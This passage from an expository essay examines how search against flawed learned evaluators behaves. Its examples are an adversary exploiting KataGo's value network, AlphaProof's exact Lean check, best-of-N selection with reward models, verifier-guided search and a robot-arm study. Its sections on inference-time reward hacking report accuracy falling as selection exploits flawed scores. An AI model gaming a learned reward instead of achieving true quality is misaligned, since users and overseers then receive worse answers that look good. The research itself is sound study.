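The Go results support part of Turner's argument. KataGo's learned evaluator had a serious error that its developers did not know how to remove, and an adversary optimised to exploit KataGo's mistakes found it. But KataGo's own search was not the optimiser that found the error, and it made the attack somewhat less effective. Go also gives some support to the practical objection, because searching with a flawed value network makes KataGo hundreds of Elo points stronger in ordinary games. Turner's mechanism is easier to see in systems that generate many options and keep the one with the highest learned score.

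### AlphaProof and the exact check

In mathematics, a program can check a finished proof exactly. In Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, a small core program called the kernel verifies every logical step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs using a method based on AlphaZero.

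AlphaProof's moves are tactics, short commands that transform what remains to be proved. Its policy network suggests tactics, and its value network estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Each tactic reduces the reward by one point. If a tactic splits the problem into several parts, the value depends on the part that needs the most steps. The tree search uses a version of AlphaZero's PUCT formula. Lean runs each tactic and rejects invalid ones. When the search finds a complete proof, a separate run of Lean checks the whole file.

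More search helped on all three sets of test problems. The table gives the share of problems solved, with computing time measured on Google's AI chips (TPUs):

| Computing per problem | High-school competitions (miniF2F) | Past International Olympiads | Putnam (undergraduate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 500 TPU days, with further training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

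In the last row, the networks also kept training on variants of the problem they were trying to solve. AlphaProof used this method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of training on each. It did not solve the other two, both in combinatorics.

An error in AlphaProof's value network can waste time or make the search miss a proof, but it can't turn an invalid proof into a valid one. AlphaProof learns only from successful proofs and disproofs, so its value network gets no direct training on failed attempts and may be too optimistic about dead ends. *Aristotle* (2025) and *NanoProof* (2026) describe other provers that combine a learned value function with Lean in the same way.

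Go also has an exact check, the final score, but KataGo has to commit to each move long before anyone can score the game, and it cannot take a move back. AlphaProof submits a proof only after Lean has verified all of it, and it can give up without submitting a false one. It also has no opponent to lead it into positions that it misjudges. An exact criterion therefore protects an agent from errors in its own estimates only if the agent can apply it before acting.

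### What Lean leaves unchecked

Lean checks the theorem someone wrote, which may not be the one they meant. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 - 3 equals 0. The claim that a - b is never negative is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean would accept a proof of it for natural numbers.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of open problems written in Lean, lists this kind of error along with missing brackets, wrong quantifiers ("for all" instead of "there exists") and missing assumptions. Sometimes the published source is itself mistaken. Across the validation and test sets of miniF2F, a widely used benchmark, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems that nobody could prove as stated, as well as others that the translation into Lean had made too easy. (Hubert and colleagues used a corrected version.)

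Such mistakes also occur when AI does the translating. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports valid proofs of statements that were weaker or more specialised than the intended theorems. People had to review the statements' mathematical meaning to catch these errors. With one attempt per problem, AlphaProof's translation model correctly translated 60% of 50 Olympiad problems, but only a third of the combinatorics problems.

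AlphaProof could still train on the mistranslated problems because each was a definite statement to prove or disprove. For the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand because the formal statements had to keep the original meaning. The exact check thus rules out false proofs, but people still have to get the statement right, and the networks still have to find a proof.

### Language models and learned scores

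Most questions people ask language models have no automatic checker like Lean. A common substitute is a reward model, a network trained to score answers. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the program returns the one with the highest score.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on problems with known answers. They used the reward model to pick one of up to 512 answers, then checked whether it was correct. They also tried a pessimistic score, which subtracts a penalty for answers that look different from the model's typical ones.

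| Problem set | Reward model: best accuracy, then at N = 512 | With penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K rose at first and then fell as N grew. Beyond some point, then, more search lowered true quality, even though nobody was trying to fool the reward model. The penalty reduced the decline on all three sets. On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score, which suggests that the score was unreliable there. Both models were small, so a stronger reward model might do better.

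*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling.

Search can also use a learned score before an answer is finished. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a model write solutions step by step while a learned verifier decided which partial solutions to continue. They compared this with writing many complete solutions, and counted a problem as solved if any solution reached the right answer. On the harder problem set, search guided by one type of verifier solved more problems when each method produced one solution, but fewer when each produced four, and at 32 it trailed by about 20 percentage points.

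In 77% to 89% of the failed searches analysed, the verifier had at some stage discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded. The disadvantage was greater on harder and less familiar problems. Producing more solutions still helped the guided search, but less than it helped plain sampling. The comparison also assumes that something can recognise the one correct solution among 32. An exact checker like Lean can do this, but without one, plain sampling needs another way to choose a solution.

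Learned checking can also improve with more computing. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro both to write answers and to check them repeatedly. Accuracy rose most when the numbers of answers and checks increased together. Even among questions with at least one correct answer, the program picked a correct one more often as it generated more answers. So more computing does not have to reduce accuracy when the verifier is flawed, at least within the range tested.

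### The same search with a perfect and a flawed check

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same search with perfect and flawed evaluators on a simulated robot arm, a comparison missing from the language-model experiments. A trained policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and the evaluator simulated each one and scored it for progress and safety. The flawed evaluators misplaced objects by about 10 centimetres or simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly.

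| Selection | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no choice | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, flawed verifier | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, searching with a flawed verifier was still better than not searching. It achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

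Results got worse in some groups of tasks. In one group, with the arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75 proposals. Each figure covers only 50 runs, and the researchers chose this group because it showed the effect, so chance may explain part of the drop.

The individual choices are more direct evidence for Turner's mechanism. For decisions where they had saved all 75 proposals, Khattar and colleagues kept only the proposals that the verifier predicted to be safe and selected the one with the most predicted progress. When they allowed 75 proposals instead of five, the number of unsafe selections rose from 95 to 161. Part of this rise may come from decisions where none of the first five proposals looked safe, which the researchers left out of the count. No filter based on the verifier's predictions could have caught these unsafe selections,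 because the verifier had rated them all safe.

When the program chose less strictly, picking at random among the proposals but favouring high scores, safe completion rose by about four percentage points for the two errors in the arm's response and by about one point for misplaced objects. Making the choice almost completely random lost most of the benefit of searching.

Human judgment cannot always replace a missing exact check. In the *Heroes of the Storm* experiments, Segan and colleagues asked nine highly ranked players to compare drafts made by programs. The players agreed with the statistical models exactly half the time, no more often than chance. When they tried to pick the winners of 570 real matches from the drafts alone, they were right 60% of the time for matches at the lowest skill level and did no better than chance at higher levels.
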